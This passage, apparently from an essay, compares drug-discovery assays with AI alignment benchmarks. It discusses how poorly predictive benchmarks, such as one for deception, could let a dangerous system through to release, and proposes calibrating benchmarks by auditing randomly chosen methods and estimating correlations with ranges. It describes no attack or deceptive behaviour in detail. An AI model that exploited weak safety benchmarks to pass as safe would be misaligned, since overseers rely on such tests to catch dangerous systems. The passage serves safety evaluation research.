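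A poor assay mainly costs a drug company money, because most of the bad compounds that pass it fail in a later trial. Alignment research has no safe equivalent of that trial for a system that could do catastrophic damage, so a poor benchmark could let a dangerous system through to release. A low r is therefore more harmful in alignment than in drug research, and harder to discover.

For now, AI laboratories can run something like a trial by releasing models whose mistakes are mostly recoverable and watching what happens. Drug researchers once had a similar freedom. In Drug Target Review in October 2025, Scannell and Raminderpal Singh wrote that researchers in the 1950s to 1970s could move quickly from the laboratory to patients. Researchers found every major class of antidepressant by giving compounds to people and observing the effects. Few patients today would accept those risks, so researchers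 came to rely on less predictive tests. Alignment researchers may lose their best test in the same way once systems are too capable to release as experiments.

### Measuring how well a benchmark predicts

Laboratories could use the time before then to find out which benchmarks predict real behaviour. Drug researchers can calibrate a test by running it on drugs whose effects in people, good and bad, they already know. An AI laboratory could similarly score each training method on a benchmark, then record how models trained with it behave in use. The next generation of models would be a harder test of the benchmark.

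A test of whether the benchmark predicts how well methods work on production models would have to include methods that did badly on the benchmark. Scannell and colleagues point out that drug companies almost never learn about the good compounds their tests reject, because only the compounds that pass reach patients. A laboratory that applied only winning methods to its production models would have the same gap in its evidence. To avoid this, it could also apply some methods chosen at random from the whole leaderboard.

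The four methods per failure that Chen and colleagues audited are far too few to estimate a correlation. Even with 30 methods, a measured r of 0.3 would be consistent with a true value anywhere from about −0.07 to 0.6. The researchers could narrow that range to about 0.15 to 0.44 by auditing all 150 or so methods that their agents have already produced for one failure. The range would still be wide, given how much a difference of 0.1 can matter, but it would rule out a correlation of zero, which would make the benchmark useless.

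An audit is only a better proxy, so the laboratory would still need to test a smaller number of methods on production models, which would cost much more. Scannell and colleagues argue that such measurement is worthwhile if the better decisions are worth more than it costs, even when it leaves a lot of uncertainty. They also suggest that people who judge a test should give a numerical estimate, such as 0.7 with a range of 0.4 to 0.8, instead of calling it "good". Two researchers who both trust a deception benchmark might then find that one expects a correlation of 0.8 and the other 0.3, so only the first has reason to run another thousand experiments on it.
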